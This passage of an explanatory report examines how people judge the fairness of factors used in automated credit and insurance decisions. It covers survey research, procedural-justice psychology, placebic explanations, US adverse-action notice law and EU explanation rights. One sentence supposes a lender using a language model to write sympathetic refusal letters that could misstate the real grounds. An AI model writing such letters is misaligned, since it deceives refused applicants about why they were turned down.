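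To see how large 2.47 is, take someone who is equally likely to call a factor fair or unfair, so that the odds are 1. If they rated its relevance one point higher and everything else the same, the probability that they would call it fair would be:

2.47 / (1 + 2.47) ≈ 71%

A second point would take it to about 86%.

The two properties closest to discrimination had no significant effect, but this doesn't show that people are indifferent to discrimination. Respondents hardly agreed on which factors had these properties, and the survey left out the factors that would have raised the issue most directly. People may also think about groups more when they look at outcomes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2019 experiment by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause on predictions of crime and skin cancer. Of the mathematical definitions of fairness they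 tested, demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group, came closest to people's own views.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also examined why people disagreed. Two people might disagree about whether a court should consider trouble paying bills because one thinks money problems lead defendants to skip bail and the other doesn't. Or they might agree about that but differ on how much it should matter. The researchers fitted a single formula to predict everyone's fairness judgements from their property ratings. If people weighed the properties very differently, one formula would fail for many of them. The formula was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. The researchers concluded that people mostly weigh the properties the same way but disagree about which factors have them, particularly when the property involves cause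 and effect.

That would be encouraging, because better data might then settle many disputes about fairness. But the formula depends mostly on relevance, and whether something is "relevant" to a decision isn't obviously a matter of fact. Someone who calls a defendant's school grades irrelevant may mean that they don't predict anything, or that they are none of the judge's business. In the second case, the formula predicts one moral judgement from another, and data on school grades wouldn't settle the dispute.

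### Does "relevant" just mean "accurate"?

For *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021), Albach and James Wright surveyed 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers about 56 factors in six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Ratings of the original eight properties again predicted fairness judgements well, with accuracies from 78% for unemployment aid to 88% for loans. A formula fitted to one kind of decision also worked for the others about 80% of the time. But ratings of relevance alone often predicted the judgements as well as ratings of all eight properties together.

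Albach thought that respondents might be using "relevant" to mean either "fair" or "likely to make decisions more accurate". To find out, Albach gave 585 new respondents a version that replaced the statement about relevance with one saying that the factor would make decisions more accurate. If "relevant" had only meant "fair", the new statement should have predicted fairness judgements much less well. With all eight properties in the formula, predictions got worse in five of the six domains, so some people probably had used the words interchangeably. But in most domains, the accuracy statement alone still predicted fairness judgements better than the other seven properties combined. Albach concluded that people mainly consider whether a factor makes decisions more accurate.

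The result doesn't hold for everyone. When Albach removed white respondents from the hospital data, the best single predictor in the remaining data was whether the factor caused the outcome. When Albach removed men from the insurance data, accuracy became much less important too.

Albach's conclusion seems to support the car-age lender, since it suggests that people accept any factor that is predictive. In Kiviat's survey, however, people rejected many factors even after hearing that all of them were predictive. The results may differ partly because the surveys measured different things. Albach asked whether people themselves thought a factor would improve accuracy, while Kiviat told people what the companies said, and some of her respondents didn't believe it.

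The influence could also run the other way. People who think a factor is unfair may be reluctant to admit that it predicts anything, and so rate its accuracy low. Albach's respondents gave both ratings in the same sitting, so it is hard to tell which rating influenced the other. Kiviat told all her respondents that the data were predictive, so her survey has no comparison group and can't settle the question either. A better test would be to show only half the respondents convincing evidence that a factor is predictive.

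Evidence on informed recognition is limited so far. Telling people about a correlation doesn't seem to persuade most of them by itself. Explaining why the correlation exists may be more persuasive, since many of Kiviat's respondents came up with their own explanations.

### How insurers made their case

Lawmakers reacted to unexplained correlations much as the public did. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Kiviat studied the US debate over car insurers that set prices by credit score. Her material included thousands of pages of documents and 28 hours of testimony, according to The Society Pages. Insurers argued that the scores were fair to use because they predicted claims. Lawmakers wanted to know why the scores predicted claims, and objected when people seemed to be held accountable for things that weren't their fault.

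When statistics failed to persuade, insurers began to argue that a good credit score was a sign of personal responsibility, and that responsible people have fewer accidents. Some of Kiviat's survey respondents later made the same argument unprompted. It hasn't persuaded most of the public, since only 36% thought it fair for insurers to use credit scores. Kiviat still expects companies to keep making such arguments, because a factor that seems to reveal character is easier to defend than one that merely correlates with the outcome.

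Critics could reply to this argument that a score can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with responsibility. Many lawmakers therefore wanted exceptions for bereavement and other "extraordinary life circumstances". The National Conference of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) had adopted a model law on credit information in 2002, and 26 states had taken it up by 2009 (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). That year NCOIL moved the exceptions from a drafting note into the model law's text. They were meant for customers who found themselves "jobless, sick, divorced or deployed overseas" (Carr, 2009, *NCOIL Revised Credit-Scoring Model to Provide Relief for Catastrophic Events*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 094-0245*, a customer has to explain in a signed letter how the event hurt them, and the insurer must then consider an exception.

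These exceptions deal with the lumping problem by letting some people show that they don't belong with the rest. But they help only people whose misfortune lawmakers recognise as blameless. Someone whose score is low after fifteen years of bad wages, for example, has no single event to put in the letter. The Society Pages asks who will be protected if we think algorithms are unfair only for "good" people.

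### Who gets asked

Most respondents to surveys of the general public will never face the decision in question. This matters for actual recognition, which depends on what the person being decided about thinks.

Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 people in the US about eight factors in bail decisions, including age, sex and race. The roughly one in seven who had attended a bail hearing rated the fairness of using juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than other respondents, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. This group was small and may have differed in other ways, so attending a hearing might not explain the gap. But the gap suggests that people closer to a decision may object to factors that others would accept.

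Very conservative respondents rated the factors about a point fairer than very liberal ones did. Yet respondents across the political range put the eight factors in nearly the same order of fairness, with the current charges and adult record near the top and race and sex at the bottom.

It is much less clear how far any of this holds outside the US. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how people judge the fairness of automated decisions. Of these, 23 took place only in the US, one only in South Korea and one only in China, while four covered several countries. The researchers who ran the 2018 bail survey expect the common way of weighing factors that they found to depend on a society's norms, and they deny that it is "objectively true".

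### What a majority can't settle

Opinion about which grounds are relevant has changed over time. Kiviat gives the example of paying married men more because they had families to support, which people once thought defensible. If majority opinion settled moral relevance, marital status would have been a proper ground for setting wages until enough people changed their minds. Most critics of the old practice would say it was wrong all along.

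People can also accept a factor for bad reasons. Suppose the lender that uses car age told customers that people with old cars neglect both their belongings and their debts. Kiviat's findings suggest that this explanation might persuade customers more effectively than a table of default rates. It would also insult thrifty borrowers who take good care of their old cars. The actual connection between car age and default would not change, so the lender would gain only perceived legitimacy.

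Respondents also often lack information they need for a considered judgement. Kiviat's scenarios left out how using a factor would affect prices or access to loans. On a contractualist view, people have to compare these effects before they can reasonably reject a rule. Some who objected to the use of past addresses might change their minds if it lowered their own interest rate, and others might object more strongly if they learned whom it excluded.

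These surveys are still useful to a lender. If three-quarters of people reject a factor, the lender should expect to have to defend it, and their objections show what it would have to answer. But whether an objection is valid doesn't depend on how many people share it. The respondent who compared night-shift workers with drug dealers had noticed a real fault in the insurer's category, and it would still be a fault if every other respondent had called the factor fair.

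## Do relevant reasons make people accept decisions that go against them?

Someone who has just been refused a loan may care less than a survey respondent does about whether the lender had a relevant reason. Psychologists have studied reactions to such decisions since the 1970s, mostly as part of research on *procedural justice*, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision rather than of its outcome. Relevance has a surprisingly small place in their main theories.

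### Having a say

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started with disputes settled by a judge or another third party. As Brockner and Wiesenfeld explain in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (1996), Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of control. People have *process control* if they can present evidence on their own behalf before the decision, and *decision control* if they have a say in the decision itself.

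LaTour, Houlden and colleagues describe in *Procedure* (1976) an earlier experiment in which participants compared five ways of settling a dispute. Some knew that the evidence favoured them, some knew that it favoured the other side, and some didn't know which position they would be in, an idea the researchers took from Rawls. Whatever their position, participants most liked the adversary procedure, in which each side presents its own case and a judge decides. They ranked bargaining, which involves no judge, last. People seem willing to let someone else decide if they can make their own case first.

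For *Decision Control and Process Control*, researchers put 119 students into what looked like conflicts with other students. Participants with more influence over the content of the hearing judged the procedure fairer, whether or not the result was binding.

Our applicant had very little process control, since the lender took four facts from a form and ran the model. If the lender had invited them to explain the car or send proof of savings, they would probably have had a higher opinion of the procedure. But the lender could have listened and still refused them because of the car.

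Gerald Leventhal and colleagues proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure as fair if it follows six rules. The car-age lender could follow most of them:

| Leventhal's rule | Could the car-age lender follow it? |
|---|---|
| Be consistent | Yes, everyone faces the same 6% cut-off |
| Keep self-interest out | Not really, since the lender is protecting its own profits |
| Use accurate information | Yes, the car really is fourteen years old |
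| Allow corrections | Yes, applicants could correct a wrong date |
| Represent everyone's interests | Perhaps, by consulting borrowers |
| Follow moral and ethical standards | Only if the car's age is a proper ground |

The last rule involves relevance most clearly, but it gives no help in deciding which grounds are proper.

The psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, emphasised voice, neutrality, respect and trust. People want to tell their side, and they want an authority that applies its rules evenly, treats them politely and sincerely tries to do what is right for them. Tyler and Allan Lind argued that this is because people care about their standing in a group and take their treatment by its authorities as a sign of it. Neutrality comes closest to relevance, because it excludes personal dislikes and whims, but a model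 that counts an old car against everybody is neutral in this sense even if people consider the car irrelevant.

This gap can be easy to miss because "procedural fairness" is used in different ways. Starke and colleagues point out that some computer scientists use it to mean little more than the choice of factors, while social scientists usually include things like consistency and the chance to have a decision reversed. Evidence that people value procedural fairness in the social scientists' sense therefore doesn't show that they value the use of relevant factors.

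### Tests that resemble the job

Psychologists have studied relevance much more directly in hiring. *Applicant Reactions to Hiring Procedures* (Truxillo, Bauer and Garcia, 2017) sets out ten rules, proposed by Stephen Gilliland in 1993, that affect whether job applicants find a selection process fair. One is *job-relatedness*, the extent to which a test seems to measure aspects of the job. Two similar rules are that applicants should have an opportunity to show what they can do and that interviewers should ask only proper questions. The other seven cover matters such as honesty, feedback and warmth.

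Hausknecht, Day and Thomas (2004), in *Applicant Reactions to Selection Procedures*, combined the results of 86 samples. They divided job-relatedness into *face validity*, meaning roughly that the test looks like the job to applicants, and *perceived predictive validity*, meaning that applicants think it predicts how well people will do the job. The average correlations with applicants' reactions were 0.50 for face validity and 0.54 for perceived predictive validity. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in reactions that goes with each belief:

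0.50² = 25%

0.54² = 29%

These are large figures for this kind of research. The correlations with age, gender and ethnic background were between −0.03 and 0.05. The two shares overlap, so we can't add them together.

Perceived predictive validity is the belief that a test is statistically relevant. Face validity means that a test looks like the job, as a typing test does for a typist. It is closer to what the borrower finds missing from the question about the car, since a car has little obvious connection to a debt. Applicants who saw either quality in a test reacted better to it.

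Their preferences among methods fit this fairly well. Interviews got the highest average rating, 3.84, followed by work samples at 3.63. Biodata, which are facts about a person's background, such as the age of their car, got 2.81. Graphology, which judges people by their handwriting, came last with 1.76.

But applicants can be wrong about which methods work. Truxillo and colleagues give the example of unstructured interviews, which people like even though they aren't among the most valid methods. An employer could presumably also make a test look more relevant by rewriting its questions in the language of the job, without making it any better at predicting performance.

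The correlations don't show that relevance *causes* the better reactions, either. Someone who likes a company may judge its tests more generously. Half of the samples involved hypothetical applications, mostly by college students, and in those samples perceived fairness was more closely tied to what people said they would do than it was in samples of real applications. Correlations also tended to be higher when researchers measured perceptions and reactions at the same time. Truxillo and others explained to real police candidates why the selection process was fair. The explanation affected how fair the candidates thought the process was, but not how many dropped out during training.

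### How much depends on winning

Passing a test may also make job applicants think it more relevant. According to Truxillo and colleagues, the outcome is perhaps the most consistent influence on how applicants react.

To separate its effect from everything else, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, assigned outcomes at random. They told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk that an algorithm had examined their work history to decide whether they deserved a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. There was no such algorithm, and chance decided who passed. Workers who failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale. Ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, so the difference was:

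1.04 / 1.5 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

Even workers who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they did.

Some workers also learned that the algorithm made mistakes much more often for certain groups. For example, its error rate was 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. This lowered the ratings by only 0.41 points. People apparently minded their own failure more than bias against groups.

Telling workers that the organisation published the features and methods it used made no significant difference overall. It did increase the damage from biased error rates by about half a point, perhaps because publishing the details made the organisation seem aware of the problem. But this was a weak test of reasons, because workers heard only that an explanation existed somewhere on the web, and nobody told them why they had failed.

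Procedures still matter, even though outcomes have a strong effect. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples and found that fair procedures had more influence on people's reactions when the outcome was bad. In one experiment by Jerald Greenberg, participants did clerical work and some were paid less than their work deserved. Greenberg also varied whether the method for assessing their work was valid and how considerately the experimenter treated them. Participants could take money that wasn't theirs, and they stole the most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. A valid method of assessment is close to what this report calls a relevant ground, so the result is some evidence that relevance matters to people who lose out.

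A fair process can, however, make rejected people think worse of themselves, because it is harder to blame the test. Our applicant can shrug off a refusal based on a car, while somebody refused for six missed payments may feel that they have let themselves down. The findings are mixed, since another study found that confidence was lowest among applicants who both failed to get a job and thought the process unfair. Still, a lender shouldn't assume that people will find a relevant reason the easiest to hear.

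### Reasons from a computer

Experiments on automated decisions have come closer to separating a good reason from a good outcome. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, held the outcome constant by making every decision a bad one. They described fictional people whom a computer had, for example, denied a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, and gave reasons in four styles:

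- *Input influence* listed the factors and how much each had counted for or against the person.
- *Sensitivity* described what would have had to be different for a better result.
- *Case-based* explanations described a similar person from the past and what happened to them.
- *Demographic* explanations gave statistics for people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

The researchers first interviewed 19 people while they read the cases. The remark in the title came from someone who objected that the computer had ignored a man's ability and success. Another participant called the comparisons "just random stats, not reasons". Yet some readily accepted decisions based on a person's own past, such as refusing a loan to someone who had failed to repay one. One participant thought existing debts were relevant to a loan but that the computer had given them too much weight, a complaint that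 a list of permitted factors would not address.

In an online experiment, 325 people in the UK each saw 12 cases, either with explanations in a single style or with none. Style made little difference to most ratings. The researchers also looked at how the ratings went together:

| Rating | Correlation with "fair process" | Correlation with "deserved outcome" |
|---|---|---|
| The factors were appropriate | 0.60 | 0.51 |
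| I understand how the decision was made | 0.40 | 0.36 |

This is probably the best evidence here that people want a relevant reason and not just an intelligible one. But as in the hiring research, participants gave all their ratings together, so they may have called the factors inappropriate because they disliked the decision. They were also judging refusals given to strangers, and an applicant with rent to pay might react quite differently to being refused.

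A third group of 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same loan and insurance cases, which made the differences between styles clearer. For loans, the reported statistics imply that style accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings of the process when people saw one style, and about 8% when they saw all four. Case-based explanations did worst, and even lowered ratings of whether the factors were appropriate, although the factors were the same in every style. A lender could therefore make the car seem more relevant by presenting the reason differently.

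In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with a working model that predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. Each of 160 Mechanical Turk workers judged six cases and saw one style of explanation. For some defendants, a change of race would have reversed the prediction, and a sensitivity explanation showed this explicitly. It lowered fairness ratings among participants who thought using race was unfair. The third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral factor didn't react negatively to it.

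So an informative reason could make a decision seem less fair if it revealed a ground that people thought improper. We would expect this if relevance matters, but the evidence is fairly thin. Each condition had only about 20 people, the key result was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), and the researchers asked for views on race after participants had judged the cases, which could have affected their answers. Race is also a much more contentious factor than a car.

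These experiments used short explanations that the researchers wrote by hand or generated from templates. A lender could now have a language model write each applicant a fluent and sympathetic letter. If Tyler is right, such a letter might well make the refusal seem fairer, even if the lender's grounds were no better and even if the letter misstated them.

### "Because I have to make copies"

The psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested how much a reason needs to contain in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter approached people who were about to use a library copier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer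 pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more. The table gives the share who agreed:

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

When people were asked for a small favour, a reason that explained nothing raised agreement by 33 percentage points, and a real reason raised it by 34. For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference and the real one raised agreement by 18 points. Each large-favour group had about 25 people, so the 18-point increase could be due to chance.

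Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got explanations with no information in them. People trusted the system about as much with the empty explanations as with the real ones. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and the stakes of a meal recommendation are low.

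A lender can give an empty reason, such as "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria." This sentence contains no specific ground for the refusal, so any applicants who accept it do so without recognizing a ground as relevant.

A defender of the recognition standard could answer that a loan is more like a large favour, and the empty reason failed for large favours. That is reasonable for mortgages, but less convincing for small decisions that people hardly think about, like a slightly higher insurance premium, which are the kind firms make most often. Letting someone go first at a copier is also different from putting up with a refusal, so the copier results may not apply exactly to either large or small decisions.

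Even so, these findings add to the case against using actual recognition as a test of relevance. Besides giving applicants a veto, that test would let a lender win their agreement with courtesy, a chance to speak or a well-chosen style of explanation. Informed recognition is less vulnerable to this, because an empty reason has no connection to the decision for people to understand, but the outcome can still influence it.

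Researchers could reduce these problems by changing when and how they ask. Thibaut and Walker's team studied some people who didn't yet know which side the evidence would favour, and a lender could ask people about the factors it uses before telling them its decision. It could also show them competing grounds side by side, such as the car's age and a lack of savings, since Binns and colleagues found that people drew sharper distinctions when they could compare. Counting complaints after refusals would be cheaper, but people might complain less because the refusal letters were polite, even if they didn't accept the reasons.

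## What must a person who is refused be told?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants in the US to specific reasons. A lender can't legally tell an applicant only that they "did not meet our lending criteria". A federal rule called Regulation B supplies the details. Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, the lender must either send a statement of the reasons, called an *adverse-action notice*, or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for the reasons. If the applicant asks, the lender must supply them within 30 days.

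The most detailed guide to what counts as a reason is the official commentary on Regulation B, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender to disclose its principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The *stated reason*, the factor the lender gives as its ground, must therefore match the operative reason.

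The commentary includes "age of automobile" as an example, so our lender has to cite the car as its reason and can't substitute one that sounds more sensible.

The notice can leave out how or why a factor counted, so it may read "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Our applicant can probably guess that their car was too old. But another lender might find that people with brand-new cars default more often, because many of them are already paying off a large car loan. Its notice could be worded the same way. Neither notice would have to mention the 5% and the 9%, repair bills, or savings.

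So the notice rule requires lenders to disclose their real reasons, even if those reasons seem irrelevant. If a lender found that the colour of people's sneakers predicted default, it could comply by writing "colour of sneakers". The rule also does little for informed recognition. Our applicant can read the notice and decide whether they think a car's age is relevant, but nobody has to explain how it is linked to default, which might change their mind.

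The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has sample notices that lenders can copy. The first includes a checklist of 23 common reasons for refusal, such as bankruptcy, irregular employment and too much debt for the applicant's income. Most people would probably accept nearly all of them as relevant to a loan, although Kiviat's respondents were split on how often someone had moved house. The age of a car isn't on the list, so our lender would have to tick "other" and write it in. The nearest entry is about collateral, which would be false for an unsecured loan, and a lender can't tick an entry just because it is the closest. For instance, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

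### Which reason comes first?

Even an honest lender has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a lender that scores applicants with points, and they can identify different factors for the same person.

Suppose our lender turns its model into a points system in which safer applicants score higher and the pass mark is 180. Our applicant has never missed a payment but has a short credit record, so they get only 70 points for payment history. They get 60 for income, 20 for length of residence and 15 for the car, which makes 165.

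There are two methods for finding the principal reasons for a refusal, and both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for people whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for everyone who applied.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
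|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 72 | 2 | 90 | 20 |
| Income | 60 | 58 | −2 | 62 | 2 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 25 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| Age of car | 15 | 30 | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Total | 165 | 185 | 20 | 198 | 33 |

The main reason for the refusal is the car under the first method and payment history under the second, with the car next but far behind.

Neither answer is a mistake. People who barely pass this lender's test tend to have thin or patchy payment records, but they pass because of something else in their favour, often a newer car. Compared with them, our applicant has an ordinary payment history, but the applicant's car is unusually old. The average for all applicants includes many people with long, clean records who pass easily, so the applicant's short record stands out more against that average.

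We could try to settle the matter by asking which factor changed the decision. The applicant is 15 points short of the 180 needed for the loan. An average payment history would bring them to 185, which is enough. A car as new as those of the people who barely passed would bring them to exactly 180, which is also enough, but an average car would bring them only to 172. Whether the car changed the decision therefore depends on which car we imagine in its place.

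The lender could avoid most of this trouble by giving more than one reason. Regulation B sets no number, though the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help. If our lender gave two, the car would appear in both versions of the notice. A lender embarrassed about the car could use the second method and give only one reason, which would leave the car out. The applicant could object that the commentary forbids leaving out any principal reason, but they would first have to find out about the seven-point shortfall and then argue that it is large enough to count as one.

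### A second list of reasons

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) may also require a lender that uses a credit bureau's score to tell the applicant the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. These factors explain the score, but they may not be the lender's reasons for the refusal. A bureau might report that the applicant's accounts are too new, while the lender turned them down because of the car. The commentary treats the two duties as separate, so a lender can't satisfy ECOA by passing on the bureau's key factors.

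The FCRA defines key factors as "all relevant elements or reasons adversely affecting the credit score", listed in order of their effect on it. "Relevant" appears to mean only that the factor lowered the score, so a bureau that gave points for sneaker colour would have to list it if it lowered someone's score.

As the CFPB notes in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), ECOA's notice rules apply only to creditors, while the FCRA's apply to anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers. But the FCRA's rules give people less information. An employer who rejects an applicant after reading a background report has to tell the applicant that it used the report and who supplied it, so that the applicant can check the report for errors. The employer doesn't have to say what in the report led to the rejection.

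### When each factor doesn't have its own points

The commentary's two methods work well for a scorecard, where the car's 15 points are the same whatever else is on the form. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, which makes the reason for a refusal harder to identify.

Suppose such a model estimates a 4% risk for someone with a newer car and a settled address. An old car alone raises this to 5%, and so does a recent move. Together they raise it to 10%, perhaps because people who have just paid for a move have no money left for car repairs. If the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 6%, it refuses only people who have both an old car and a recent move.

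A popular way to divide the blame is to calculate *Shapley values*, which average what each factor adds over every order in which we could add the factors. If we add the car first, it contributes 5% − 4% = 1 percentage point. If we add it second, it contributes 10% − 5% = 5 points. The average is:

(1 + 5) / 2 = 3 percentage points

The recent move also gets 3 points. A notice listing "age of automobile" and "length of residence" would be accurate and would probably satisfy Regulation B. But the applicant wouldn't learn that neither the car nor the move would have led to a refusal on its own.

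The CFPB issued two circulars about the notices lenders send when they use complex models to refuse credit. In the first, in May 2022, it told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons for a refusal, even if they don't understand the algorithm well enough to explain it.

The second, from September 2023, dealt with reasons that are true but vague. If a model turns someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't specific enough, even if the lender considers profession a sign of future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop probably can't just write "purchasing history", and may have to name the type of shop. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced people's credit limits partly because they used their cards at places like pawn shops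 and nightclubs.

The CFPB recognised that such factors might surprise people. It thought candour mattered more in those cases because lenders don't have to explain the connection. A customer who knows that a payment at a nightclub lowered their limit can at least complain about it. The circular leaves open whether a lender should consider nightclubs at all, though it reminds lenders that some factors may be illegal because they discriminate.

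The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 67 withdrawals that day and found no criticism of any particular interpretation in the CFPB's notice. The agency explained that it now opposed guidance that adds to firms' compliance burdens and that it was reducing its own enforcement.

The withdrawal has a limited effect because the circulars only interpreted rules that are still in force. NCLC points out that ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary all survived it. A 2026 rule on disparate impact changed other parts of Regulation B, but lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The "age of automobile" example is in the commentary, so our lender must still name the car. The withdrawal did leave lenders without a clear statement of how the federal regulator would apply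 the duty to give reasons to unusual data, and it reduced the federal pressure on them to comply.

### The drop-down menu

States can still enforce these rules. On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general's office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used scoring models (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Most of the allegations were about discrimination, but some concerned what Earnest told the people it refused.

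The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that Earnest's employees sometimes gave the wrong reasons for refusing an applicant. When they turned down an application by hand, they picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out some of the facts about education that Earnest's models used to score applicants, such as the rank of their school, their type of degree and the *cohort default rate*, which is the share of a school's former students who default on their loans. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another one.

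Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. This model sometimes failed to produce one, and an employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application without being able to see how it had reached that decision.

Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them. But the account is plausible, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone. One person could have written the menu of reasons and another changed the model, so that the two no longer matched. An applicant refused partly because of how other students at their college had repaid their loans might then have received a letter citing something else, and would have had no reason to doubt it.

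Earnest agreed to use models that people can interpret, to have a way of checking each reason on every notice, and to make sure the reasons are specific and accurate. It also agreed to stop using school rank and the cohort default rate. The attorney general objected that the default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An applicant might have objected more simply that other people's unpaid loans had nothing to do with them, but the attorney general didn't rely on that argument.

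### What can anyone do with a reason?

Regulators usually say that adverse-action notices are meant to help reveal discrimination and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances next time. If the lender had recorded a four-year-old car as fourteen years old, an applicant who received a notice about the car would know what to dispute.

Notices are less useful to someone who wants to know whether the factor was reasonable. Selbst and Barocas's point about nonintuitive models applies here, since naming the car doesn't justify using it. Our applicant would also need to know why the lender included the car, what alternatives it tried and how much the car improved its predictions. The notice doesn't have to include any of this.

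Advice on improving one's chances also has problems. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examine notices like these and *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Both select a few factors from many and are useful only if certain assumptions hold.

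One assumption is that people can change one factor without affecting the others. Suppose our applicant takes a better job in another town, as most people would advise. They gain 12 points for income but lose 15 for their new address, so their total falls from 165 to 162, which puts them further from getting the loan.

Points are also a poor measure of how much a person would have to do. Closing a 15-point gap on the car might take an afternoon and several thousand dollars, while closing a 20-point gap on payment history might take years of repayments but cost nothing extra. Which is easier depends on the person, and ranking factors by points doesn't account for that.

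The advice also takes no account of the rest of the person's life. Our applicant could reach the pass mark by borrowing money for a newer car, but they would then have a debt they didn't need, and they wanted the original loan for something else. By the time they reapply, the lender may also have retrained its model or raised the pass mark.

Lenders could give better advice if they knew more about each applicant. But Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that a lender would have to ask applicants detailed questions about their circumstances to learn which changes are realistic for them, and many would find the questions intrusive. Otherwise the lender has to guess. Either way, it has considerable power over what applicants find out, as the choice between the two scoring methods already suggested.

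These are good reasons not to expect much useful advice from a notice, but they are weaker objections to requiring notices at all. Without the rule, our applicant would not know to ask about the car, and neither would a journalist or a state attorney general. A lender that has to write "age of automobile" to thousands of people may also reconsider using the factor because of the complaints, though a lender that doesn't mind complaints can keep using it.

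### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

The EU Court of Justice largely settled this question on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check found she wasn't creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the credit-reporting firm had reached this result, but the firm claimed its method was a trade secret.

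The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data to produce her credit profile. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so the firm couldn't just send her an algorithm or a complicated formula. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the firm thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see. National law could not set a general rule that trade secrets defeat such requests.

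The GDPR right would probably apply to our applicant, because the lender decides with its model alone, and it would get the applicant more than the three words on an American notice. The lender might have to explain that it compares applicants with past borrowers, counts cars more than twelve years old as a sign of higher risk, and would have approved the same application with a newer car. That is close to what informed recognition requires, although the lender could still leave out why people with old cars default more often, which it may not know.

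The court wanted people to be able to contest decisions, and they can do that much better if they know how a decision was made. But an accurate explanation satisfies the right to an explanation even if it reveals a ground that the customer finds absurd.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that set prices for life and health insurance, but not those that set prices for car insurance. The right applies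 only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them. The right in Article 86 may not be much use until those rules apply.

For loans, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive may matter more because it is more specific. EU countries had to start applying it on November 20, 2026. If a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness partly by automated means, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and have a person review the decision.

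### Colorado's second attempt

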